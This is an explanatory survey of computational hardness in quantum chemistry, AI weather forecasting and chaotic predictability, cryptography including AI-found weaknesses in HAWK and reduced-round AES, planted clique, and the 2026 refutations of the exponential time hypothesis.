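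James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist at Dartmouth College, told Quanta Magazine that 20 years of work on one molecule may not transfer to others. *From Promise to Practice* points out that strongly interacting electrons matter in many industrial problems besides the famous examples. *Utility-scale quantum computational chemistry* (2026) notes that classical wavefunction methods also have unknown errors that vary from system to system. Chan agrees that quantum algorithms would give more reliable error estimates if the algorithms start from a good state, and he would welcome even a speedup by a large constant factor.

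Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, found a serious error of this kind in published DMRG energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. The energies were too high by up to 20 kilocalories per mole because the calculations had settled on the wrong state, even though they passed the usual test for convergence. This matters for proposals to use DMRG results as the standard that quantum computers must beat, such as the one in *Hunting for quantum advantage in electronic structure calculations* (2026).

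Koh and colleagues also compared the prices of quantum and classical calculations for seven systems. Even if an hour on a quantum computer cost only $7,000, the classical calculation would be cheaper for six of them. For the seventh, the cofactor, which was cheaper depended on the classical method and how they extrapolated its cost. They estimated that a quantum computer with about 16 million physical qubits (quantum bits) would take 1.4 days to do the cofactor calculation, which would cost about $230,000 at that price. Four of the seven classical calculations had not reached the target accuracy, so their costs are projections.

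Quantum hardware requirements are falling too. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that a 54-orbital model of the cofactor would take 23.6 hours on 6,808 cat qubits, which suppress one kind of error in the hardware itself. This appears to be the same model that Chan's group solved on a laptop.

Whitfield expects the real advantage of quantum computers to come from simulating how electrons move over time rather than from finding ground states. Theory supports this more strongly than an advantage for ground states, because a quantum computer can simulate the motion of any ordinary quantum system in polynomial time, and a classical method that could always do the same could efficiently simulate every quantum computer. The motion of electrons in a particular molecule may still be much easier to simulate than the hardest cases.

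## Weather forecasting

The computation needed for a weather forecast grows only polynomially with the level of detail. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture change in each cell over a short time step. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran the German model ICON with cells between 80 and 2.5 kilometres wide. The finest grid has 32 × 32 times as many cells as the coarsest and needs time steps 32 times shorter, so a forecast takes roughly 33,000 times as much computation. The computation needed for exact calculations for electrons grows far faster.

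Chaos is a more serious barrier. Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless.

### How errors grow

Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast stops being useful once its error is 32 times the initial one. Five doublings take ten days. In general, with a doubling time T, an initial error e and a largest tolerable error E, the forecast is useful for

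T × log₂(E/e) days.

| Initial error | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| Today's | 10 days |
| Half of today's | 12 days |
| A tenth | 16.6 days |
| A thousandth | 29.9 days |
| A millionth | 49.9 days |

In the table, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by two days. According to Selz and Craig, errors of today's size actually double in closer to one day, so each halving adds only about one day.

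### Physics-based and learned models

Since 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on most standard measures. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one. It repeats this step using its own predictions as input, reaching a ten-day forecast in 40 steps. GenCast, its successor, starts each 12-hour step from random noise and turns it into one plausible state of the atmosphere. Repeating the forecast with different noise produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows how uncertain the outcome is.

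The usual standard of comparison is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based forecasts take hours on a supercomputer. The running times below are for a single forecast on one of Google's AI chips:

| Learned model | Length of forecast | Running time | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, 2023 | 10 days | Under 1 minute | Better than ECMWF's main forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures |
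| GenCast, 2024 | 15 days | 8 minutes | Better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures |
| WeatherNext Cyclones, 2026 | 15 days | Under 1 minute | About a day ahead of earlier models on cyclones |

ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model in February 2025. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate and used roughly 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

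Training these models takes little compute by the standards of large AI models. GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips, and GenCast took five days on 32 newer ones. These figures exclude the computation needed to produce the training data. Both models learned from ERA5, a global record of past weather. ECMWF produced it by running a physics-based model through decades of history and repeatedly correcting it to fit the observations, which fills the gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites. Learned models generally also rely on a physics-based system to estimate the starting state for each new forecast, so they have replaced the older simulations only in the step that computes the forecast from that state.

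Many learned models also blur their forecasts, because their training penalises the average squared error. If a storm is equally likely to be in either of two places, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a weak storm in both. Selz and Craig found that most of the learned models they tested showed about as much fine detail as ICON did with 80-kilometre cells, although the learned models' grids were about three times finer. GenCast and WeatherNext reduce the blurring by producing separate possible outcomes.

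Learned models can also break down in long runs. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight of them for a simulated year and identified three kinds of failure: values that grow without bound, seasons that disappear, and too much energy in small-scale motions.

### Hurricanes

Forecasting hurricanes used to require two kinds of model. Global models predicted the track, which depends on winds over thousands of kilometres, and finer local models predicted the intensity, which depends on conditions near the storm's core. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single learned model, published in Nature that August, that predicts both. DeepMind trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure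 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind estimates that this equals about a decade of normal progress. The model uses data on a 28-kilometre grid, which many forecasters would have thought too coarse for predicting intensity. DeepMind's researchers don't fully understand why it does so well.

DeepMind's model has also forecast storms well in real time. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026, the model's track errors were smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases was more accurate than both. In October, when conventional models first predicted that Hurricane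 Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

The official forecasts in this comparison already drew on AI, because the Hurricane Center has used DeepMind's model in preparing them since 2025. Its forecasters also knowingly give up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. Lowry notes that DeepMind's early predictions for Hurricane Lowell jumped erratically, even though its track errors for that storm were the lowest of all.

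Other learned models have been much worse at intensity. On one set of cyclones, the uncorrected AIFS forecast was wrong by about 70 knots, according to ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. The correction reduced this to about 23 knots, but every system still underestimates the peak of some storms that strengthen quickly. Training is part of the cause. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, fine-tuning a model on several steps in a row improved track accuracy, but fine-tuning on single steps achieved most of that improvement with much less bias in intensity.

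### Weather without precedent

A physics-based model applies the same equations to a record heatwave as to an ordinary day, whereas a learned model must extrapolate to weather more extreme than any in its training data. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based model with GraphCast and other learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The learned models tended to underestimate record heat, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

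Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this weakness directly that year. They removed all hurricanes of Category 3 or above from a learned model's training data, and the model failed to predict Category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still predict some in that basin, apparently because its training data included similar storms from elsewhere. AlphaFold 3 likewise did much worse on complexes unlike those in its training data. The hurricane experiments did not include DeepMind's 2026 cyclone model, so it is unclear how that model would handle a storm stronger than any on record.

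### The two-week limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that better measurements cannot extend forecasts indefinitely, because smaller errors grow faster. If errors always doubled at the same rate, there would be no such limit, though the precision required would rise exponentially with the length of the forecast.

Lorenz's reasoning can be reduced to a short sum. Suppose an error confined to swirls of air of one size takes a certain time to spread to swirls twice as wide, and that this time is proportional to the width to the power 2/3. If the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes 5 days, the step before it takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0 days, and so on. Even with infinitely many steps, the total is only 13.5 days. Measuring ever smaller swirls adds ever shorter times, until someone who maps every gust gains only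 minutes over someone who misses the smallest. (The 2/3 power suits motions up to a few hundred kilometres across better than larger ones, so the total is only an illustration.)

The two-week figure is slightly older. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. Beyond the limit, a forecast for a particular day is no more accurate than assuming the average weather for the time of year (*Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, 2024). Forecasts of averages, such as whether a winter will be warmer than usual, can remain useful for longer.

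Selz and Craig studied how far ahead weather can be predicted by starting several runs of the ICON weather model from almost identical states. When the initial differences were a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty, the variance between the runs' winds grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. The growth began in areas of heavy rain, where tiny differences change which clouds form, and then spread to larger scales. The runs diverged after about 12 to 13 days, however small the initial differences were. This estimate depends on how much divergence one tolerates, and it comes from runs that all began on the same date in June 2021. Estimates from other simulations are around 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Physics World reports a much higher estimate of about 129 days, from researchers in Miami.

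Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the limit. They compared an ordinary forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly and repeated the process many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set that they optimised over 32 days, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days on a common measure. They argue that if Lorenz was right, no starting state should produce such a forecast of the real atmosphere.

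Nobody can use this method to forecast, because it requires knowing the following weeks' weather. Its results also may not show that the adjusted starting states were closer to the truth. When Vonich and Hakim put them into Pangu-Weather, another learned model, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the adjustments therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes.

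Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this by adjusting GraphCast itself, again with knowledge of the outcome:

| What they adjusted | Reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model only, with a new adjustment each day | 87% |

Changing the model while leaving the starting state alone worked almost as well as changing the starting state, so a better match with the weather isn't enough to tell which of the two was wrong. In another test, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. These changes cut GraphCast's error by 31%. The two researchers now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't tell how much of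 the improvement is real correction and how much is overfitting.

Selz and Craig raise a different objection. They ran their test on six learned models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the growth of tiny errors in a physically realistic way. In some, small errors grew no faster than large ones, which would imply that forecasts could be extended forever. In others, small errors grew faster, but only because of rounding errors and other numerical noise, which in two models vanished when Selz and Craig switched to a different kind of processor. The likely cause is the training data, ERA5, which differs from the true weather by far more than these tiny errors, so a network cannot learn from it how they grow. This doesn't noticeably affect everyday forecasts, whose initial errors are large, but it makes learned models a poor tool for finding the ultimate limit on how far ahead weather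 can be predicted.

There is some evidence on the other side. On average, the adjustments strengthened the tropical circulation, which weather-balloon data suggest is too weak in ERA5. But adding that average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%. Chaos also makes it easier to fit a known outcome, since tiny changes to the starting state can greatly alter a forecast weeks later. Running the adjusted states in a detailed physics-based model, which Vonich and Hakim suggest as future work, would be a stronger test.

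### Chaos and superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits prediction in a way that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Even with perfect equations and unlimited computing power, a superintelligence would still have to measure the starting state. Every instrument has limited precision, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Chaos amplifies that uncertainty until it affects things people care about.

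In Heninger's (2023) pinball example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces. Someone who knew the position to within a millimetre could predict about two bounces. Ten million times more precision would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

A superintelligence could build better instruments, and these could improve weather forecasts somewhat. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting today's errors in initial conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Beyond that, better measurements would add very little if Lorenz's limit holds.

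More importantly, an agent can often control what it can't predict. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the forum version of Heninger's essay, pointed out that expert players can keep a ball in play for days by catching it with the flippers and aiming for ramps where its path is predictable. Heninger had mentioned this strategy but treated it as a way of avoiding chaos. Frequent correction can also work inside a chaotic system. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and leave an error of only a millimetre, the next bounce would increase the error to five millimetres and the next nudge would reduce it again. The player would never need to predict more than one bounce ahead. Fusion reactors use similar fast feedback to hold a turbulent plasma in place.

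Commenters on the forum version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* noted that this kind of control lasts only as long as the agent keeps intervening, and that opponents who react quickly can undo a small push before it grows. Controlling the weather would be especially hard, because someone would have to measure and move air over a huge area repeatedly. A single small push would eventually have large effects, but so would measurement errors, so nobody could tell weeks in advance whether the push would send a hurricane away from Florida or towards it.

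Heninger and Johnson go on to claim that intelligence becomes "much less useful" when better predictions are impossible, but this doesn't follow from a limit on forecasting. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would apply to humans, who plan successfully in a world full of chaotic systems. Showing that a superintelligence could do little better would require showing that people have already found most of the regularities worth exploiting, which chaos theory can't do. Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, though human manipulators already succeed without predicting their victims' behavior in detail.

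An agent can also often reach its goal without predicting or controlling the chaotic part. One commenter on the pinball essay gave hurricane damage as an example. A government that cannot predict where storms will strike in 20 years can still reduce the damage by ending insurance subsidies for coastal houses.

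## Cryptography and other problems where heuristics fail

A website's public key contains, in principle, everything an attacker needs to work out the matching private key, but no published method can do it in a reasonable time. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can't predict a day next month because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. The heuristics that route lorries and check processors fail on cryptographic problems because cryptographers deliberately generate hard instances, whereas the users in earlier sections hoped theirs would be easy.

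### One-way functions

Multiplying 61 by 53 on paper is faster than finding the two primes whose product is 3,233, and the difference grows quickly with the number of digits. Multiplication of large primes is therefore the standard candidate for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. To define this precisely, suppose someone picks a random input x of length n and publishes f(x), and an attacker succeeds by finding any input that gives the same output. The function f is one-way if every polynomial-time attacker's chance of success eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power as n grows. Because x is random, the definition requires average-case hardness, which cryptographers need.

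Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Checking a guess for x takes only one evaluation of f, so if P equalled NP, attackers could reverse every such function quickly. But P ≠ NP would not be enough to make cryptography possible, because it guarantees hard instances without providing a way to generate them. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might live in, using the story of a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss with a problem he can't solve:

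| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Find a hard problem, but only with about as much work as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Set a hard problem, but without knowing the answer |
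| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Set a hard problem and know the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on a secret answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

Most cryptographers assume that we live in Cryptomania. In Heuristica, heuristics would have to work on every distribution of instances that a computer can generate efficiently, including cryptographic keys, so their success in earlier sections doesn't show that we live there. The algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 does not run in polynomial time, so it rules out none of the five worlds.

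### Factoring and ciphers

An RSA public key includes a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Trying every possible divisor of a 250-digit N would take up to 10¹²⁵ steps. In 2020 researchers factored such a number with about 2,700 years of processor-core time. They used the number field sieve, whose running time is roughly

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This grows more slowly than an exponential in the number of digits, but faster than any polynomial. RSA keys commonly have 617 digits (2,048 bits). By the formula, factoring one takes about 200 billion times as much work as factoring the 250-digit number, or some 600 trillion core-years. The extra length adds far less work for the user, since multiplying numbers 2.5 times as long takes about six times as much work by the school method.

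Clever methods have done much less against well-built ciphers. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles data in repeated rounds under a secret key, and the version with a 128-bit key uses ten rounds:

| Task | Steps by brute force | Best published method on ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a 617-digit number | 10³⁰⁸ | About 10³⁵ |
| Find a 128-bit AES key | 3 × 10³⁸ | About 10³⁸ |

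Public-key systems need mathematical structure so that the owner of the private key can undo what everyone else can't, and attackers can exploit that structure too. Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm uses it to factor integers in polynomial time. A cipher such as AES doesn't need a public key, so its designers can include as little of this structure as they like.

SAT solvers can't get around this. Anyone can write a multiplication circuit as clauses and fix its output to N, and any satisfying assignment then gives the factors. *Credimus* (2017) remarks that nobody has broken RSA this way, however well solvers do on other data. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, suggest that industrial formulas are easy because they are compressible. An airline's scheduling formula, for example, repeats the same logic many times because the airline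 has few types of aircraft and many routes. They offer factoring formulas as the opposite case. But compressibility can't be the whole explanation. Only the digits of N are random, and the multiplication circuit, with about a million nearly identical gates, is as repetitive as anything in industry. Pigeonhole formulas are also highly compressible, and clause-learning solvers fail on them.

### Why lattice reductions matter

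Cryptographers would like proof that a random key is as hard to break as the hardest one. RSA has a weaker guarantee, which is that under any given key, typical messages are as hard to decrypt as the hardest. RSA encrypts a message x as y = xᵉ, keeping only the remainder after division by N. Suppose a program can decrypt just 1% of random messages under some key. To decrypt a particular y, an attacker picks a random number r and gives the program y × rᵉ, which is the encryption of x × r and looks like any other random message. If the program succeeds, the attacker divides by r to get x. If not, the attacker tries another r, and needs about 100 attempts on average. Because this argument applies to messages under a single key, it doesn't show that typical keys are as hard to break as the hardest keys.

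In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved a result of that stronger kind for lattices. A lattice is the set of points one can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. For example, the vectors (7, 3) and (9, 4) generate a lattice that contains the much shorter vector (1, 0), which equals 4 × (7, 3) − 3 × (9, 4). Finding short vectors is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the best published methods take exponential time.

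Ajtai showed that an algorithm for finding short vectors in random lattices of a certain kind could also be used to find fairly short vectors in any lattice. The proof turns the problem for a given lattice into one about a random lattice. It scatters points so widely that their positions relative to the given lattice are almost uniformly random, then uses the algorithm to find a small combination of those positions that cancels out. The same combination of the points gives a new vector in the given lattice, and repeating the process gives shorter and shorter ones.

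A random key of this kind therefore can't come from an easy family of instances unless every lattice is easy in the same sense. Factoring has no comparable theorem. The guarantee still depends on a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, because finding "fairly short" vectors is almost certainly not NP-hard. The reduction also loses so much efficiency that designers base key sizes on the best known attacks instead.

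Practical standards also use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which keeps the keys small. Reductions for these systems guarantee only that random structured lattices are as hard as the worst structured ones, which may be easier than lattices in general. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that solves some structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly slower than polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed it within two weeks. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack "galactic" at the sizes the US standards use, because it needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and its other results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

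*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. The algorithm does show that the structure reduces security somewhat as keys grow, and CIRG expects further improvements soon.

### What AI found in deployed and proposed systems

The main evidence that a cryptographic problem is hard is that experts have tried and failed to solve it. This evidence can be weak. SIKE, a candidate in the US government's search for encryption that quantum computers can't break, survived years of review before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

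AI has now added a great deal of expert-level effort to the search for cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review but had not been deployed. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance, for roughly $100,000. The attack roughly halves HAWK's security in bits. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's small keys were much of its appeal.

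The same model made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. The improved attack is still impractical, and the full cipher is unaffected. Two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in a method the model had found in a week. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it on a small key and see whether it works.

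The findings in December may matter more, but outsiders can't assess them. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. Since those standards replace public-key systems such as RSA, the weaknesses are probably in systems of that kind. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

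*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reports that the findings alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA) and that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work. It is unclear whether all the labs did. The NSA has since disputed reports that it requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

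### The planted clique

Heuristics also fail on some problems outside cryptography. One is finding a planted clique, a group of mutual friends hidden in a random network of, for example, a million people. All other pairs are friends with probability one half. Ranking people by number of friends finds a hidden group of 10,000 but not one of 100.

Some cliques arise by chance. With n people, the expected number of cliques of size k is the number of groups of k multiplied by 2^(−k(k−1)/2). For a million people, this gives about 130 cliques of 33 and a 1 in 2,200 chance of a clique of 34. (The usual estimate of the largest chance clique in a large network, 2 log₂ n, gives 40.) A clique of 50 would therefore almost certainly be the planted one. Someone with unlimited time could find it by checking every group of 40, but there are about 10¹⁹² of them.

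Fast methods can find the hidden group only if it has around √n members, or 1,000. One method writes the network as a table with +1 for each pair of friends and −1 for each pair of strangers. A clique of k people adds a pattern of strength k to the table, which stands out from the noise in the table's largest eigenvalue once k exceeds about √n. A more refined method, which passes estimates back and forth between neighbours in the network, can find groups as small as about 0.61√n.

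Guessing some of the members helps find smaller groups. Suppose the hidden group has 500 members and two of them are guessed correctly. Those two have about 250,000 friends in common, including all the other members. The square root of 250,000 is 500, so the group is large enough for the eigenvalue method to find it among these friends. A randomly chosen pair will both be members about once in four million tries, so the search takes about four million times as long. Each further halving of the group multiplies the work by roughly n.

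Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, made this trade-off cheaper in September:

| Smallest hidden group, as a multiple of √n | For a million people | Earlier running time | Running time in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 607 | n² | n² |
| 0.33 | 332 | n³ | n^2.37 |
| 0.15 | 152 | n⁴ | n^3.25 |
| 0.08 | 76 | n⁵ | n^4.20 |

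The theorems apply as n goes to infinity, so the group sizes for a million people are only illustrative. At that size, n^4.20 is about 10²⁵ steps, and the exponent rises as the multiple of √n shrinks. The new algorithms do not contradict the planted clique conjecture, which is that no polynomial-time algorithm works when the group grows like a smaller power of n, such as n^0.49.

### Evidence that whole families of algorithms fail

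According to *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016), a proof of P ≠ NP would be unlikely to settle the conjecture, because planted clique is an average-case problem. Theorists have instead proved that particular families of algorithms fail when the clique is much smaller than √n. One family walks at random through the network's cliques, adding or dropping one person at a time. Another uses only statistical averages. The sum-of-squares family solves a series of increasingly tight relaxations, much as integer-programming solvers do, and is often more powerful than other methods. The proof for this family covers clique sizes almost up to √n.

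The fourth family, low-degree polynomials, includes counts of triangles and other small patterns. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) notes that these polynomials start to succeed at about √n, as do the known fast algorithms. The two thresholds match in so many other problems that theorists proposed the low-degree conjecture. According to this conjecture, if low-degree polynomials can't tell a planted network from a random one, no polynomial-time algorithm can either, provided that the planted distribution treats all the people alike and includes some random noise.

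That conjecture is false. In 2025 *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* refuted a version that covered slower algorithms, and in July 2026 Mao, with help from GPT models, refuted the standard version in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. Mao built networks in which any small set of pairs looks exactly like coin flips, so no count of small patterns differs on average from its value in a random network. But a simple test from linear algebra recognises these networks quickly, even after a little noise is added. Such evidence also rules out little with certainty. In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) could prove only that, for one standard kind of random matrix, counting a single pattern of fixed size must fail.

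Mao's networks have a hidden algebraic structure with no obvious counterpart in planted clique, so the result doesn't suggest a way to find cliques. But the low-degree evidence for planted clique was already weaker than it looked. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) points out that the problem has no noise, since every pair in the hidden group are friends. The low-degree conjecture would have covered only a noisy version. In some other noiseless problems, algorithms that exploit exact relations succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. Nobody has a concrete reason to think such algorithms would work on planted clique. Decades of attempts on the problem have also failed, and cryptographers rely on much the same kind of evidence.

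### How rarely a heuristic can fail

For NP-hard problems, there are theorems about how close any fast heuristic can come to perfection. Hemaspaandra and Williams survey what would follow if a polynomial-time heuristic for even one NP-hard problem made very few errors:

| Errors among inputs of length n | Consequence |
|---|---|
| At most a polynomial number, such as n³ | P = NP |
| At most a quasi-polynomial number, such as n^(log n) | Every NP problem has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, and EXP = NEXP |
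| Fewer than 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0 | The polynomial hierarchy collapses |

EXP = NEXP is the counterpart of P = NP for exponential running times. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes above NP, and most theorists believe its levels are all different. The first row follows from a 1991 theorem by Mitsunori Ogiwara and Osamu Watanabe. A heuristic with so few errors would solve the problem exactly if it had a list of its mistakes, and the theorem implies that if such a heuristic existed, a fast algorithm could solve the problem exactly without the list.

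These limits are easy to overlook. Hemaspaandra and Williams recall a doctoral candidate who believed that the errors of his heuristic fell within the bound in the second row, and who did not realise that such a heuristic would transform complexity theory.

The limits are also very weak in practice. For inputs of 1,000 bits, n³ is a billion and there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs, so the first row concerns error rates of around one in 10²⁹². A heuristic that failed on one input in a trillion would not contradict any of these theorems.

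Counting errors can also be misleading. Take any NP-complete problem and require each instance of m bits to be followed by m² + 2 ones. The new problem is still NP-complete. A 100-bit instance now has 10,102 bits, and a heuristic that always answers no is wrong on at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰¹⁰² inputs of that length. The heuristic is still useless to anyone with a real instance, because it gives the same answer to all of them.

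If every fast heuristic fails on a large share of the inputs to some NP problem, then every fast heuristic also fails on at least about 2^(n^ε) inputs of length n, for some ε > 0, in each of the well-known NP-complete problems, including SAT. The reductions between problems can make inputs much longer, so instances that were common in the first problem may be extremely rare in the second. SAT can therefore contain an enormous number of formulas that are as hard to solve as a cipher is to break, even if an engineer checking circuits never encounters one.

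## Hardness conjectures that AI settled in 2026

If P ≠ NP, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but the best algorithm could still take anywhere from slightly more than polynomial time to fully exponential time. Theorists wanted sharper predictions, so they adopted stronger conjectures and derived many other hardness results from them. In the autumn of 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted three of the best-known conjectures about hardness and proved two others. They also settled how fast matrices can be multiplied. The companies published most of the proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

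### The exponential time hypothesis

Trying every assignment for a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019) reports that by 2019 the record for algorithms that use random choices was 1.307ⁿ. For 100 variables, these step counts are about 10³⁰, 8 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10¹¹.

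In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this progress had a limit. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The strong version (SETH) is that the best possible running time for k-SAT, where clauses can have up to k terms, gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as k grows.

Reductions extended these limits to other problems. If ETH were true, finding the largest clique among n people would take exponential time, and no method for finding a clique of k people could be much better than trying every group of k. SETH had consequences even for problems with polynomial algorithms. One is the orthogonal vectors problem, which is like looking through n people's lists of hobbies for two people with no hobby in common. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps, and under SETH no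 algorithm could solve the problem in n^1.99 steps.

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October. Its algorithm solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The O hides a constant. Since log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c, so ETH is false. SETH is false too, because it implies ETH. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding one.

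Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate proof. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. Kintali's abstract, which Cook quotes, lists four ingredients. The first, sparsification, starts by finding a group of terms that many clauses share. If any of those terms is true, all of these clauses are satisfied, and if they are all false, the clauses become shorter. Splitting repeatedly into these two cases leaves a manageable number of formulas with few clauses each. The second ingredient limits how often each variable occurs. One way to do this is to give a common variable several copies and add clauses that force the copies to agree. The other two, "spectral replacement" and "rational interpolation", are algebraic. Rational interpolation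 reconstructs a ratio of two polynomials from its values at enough points, much as two points determine a line.

### Why the new algorithm is galactic

The exponent shrinks extremely slowly compared with n. The table takes the hidden constant to be 1 and uses logarithms to base 2:

| Variables | Exponent in the new bound | Exponent for 1.307ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05n | 0.39n |
| 1 million | 0.97n | 0.39n |
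| 10⁸⁰ (roughly the atoms in the observable universe) | 0.49n | 0.39n |
| 2^131,071 | 0.05n | 0.39n |

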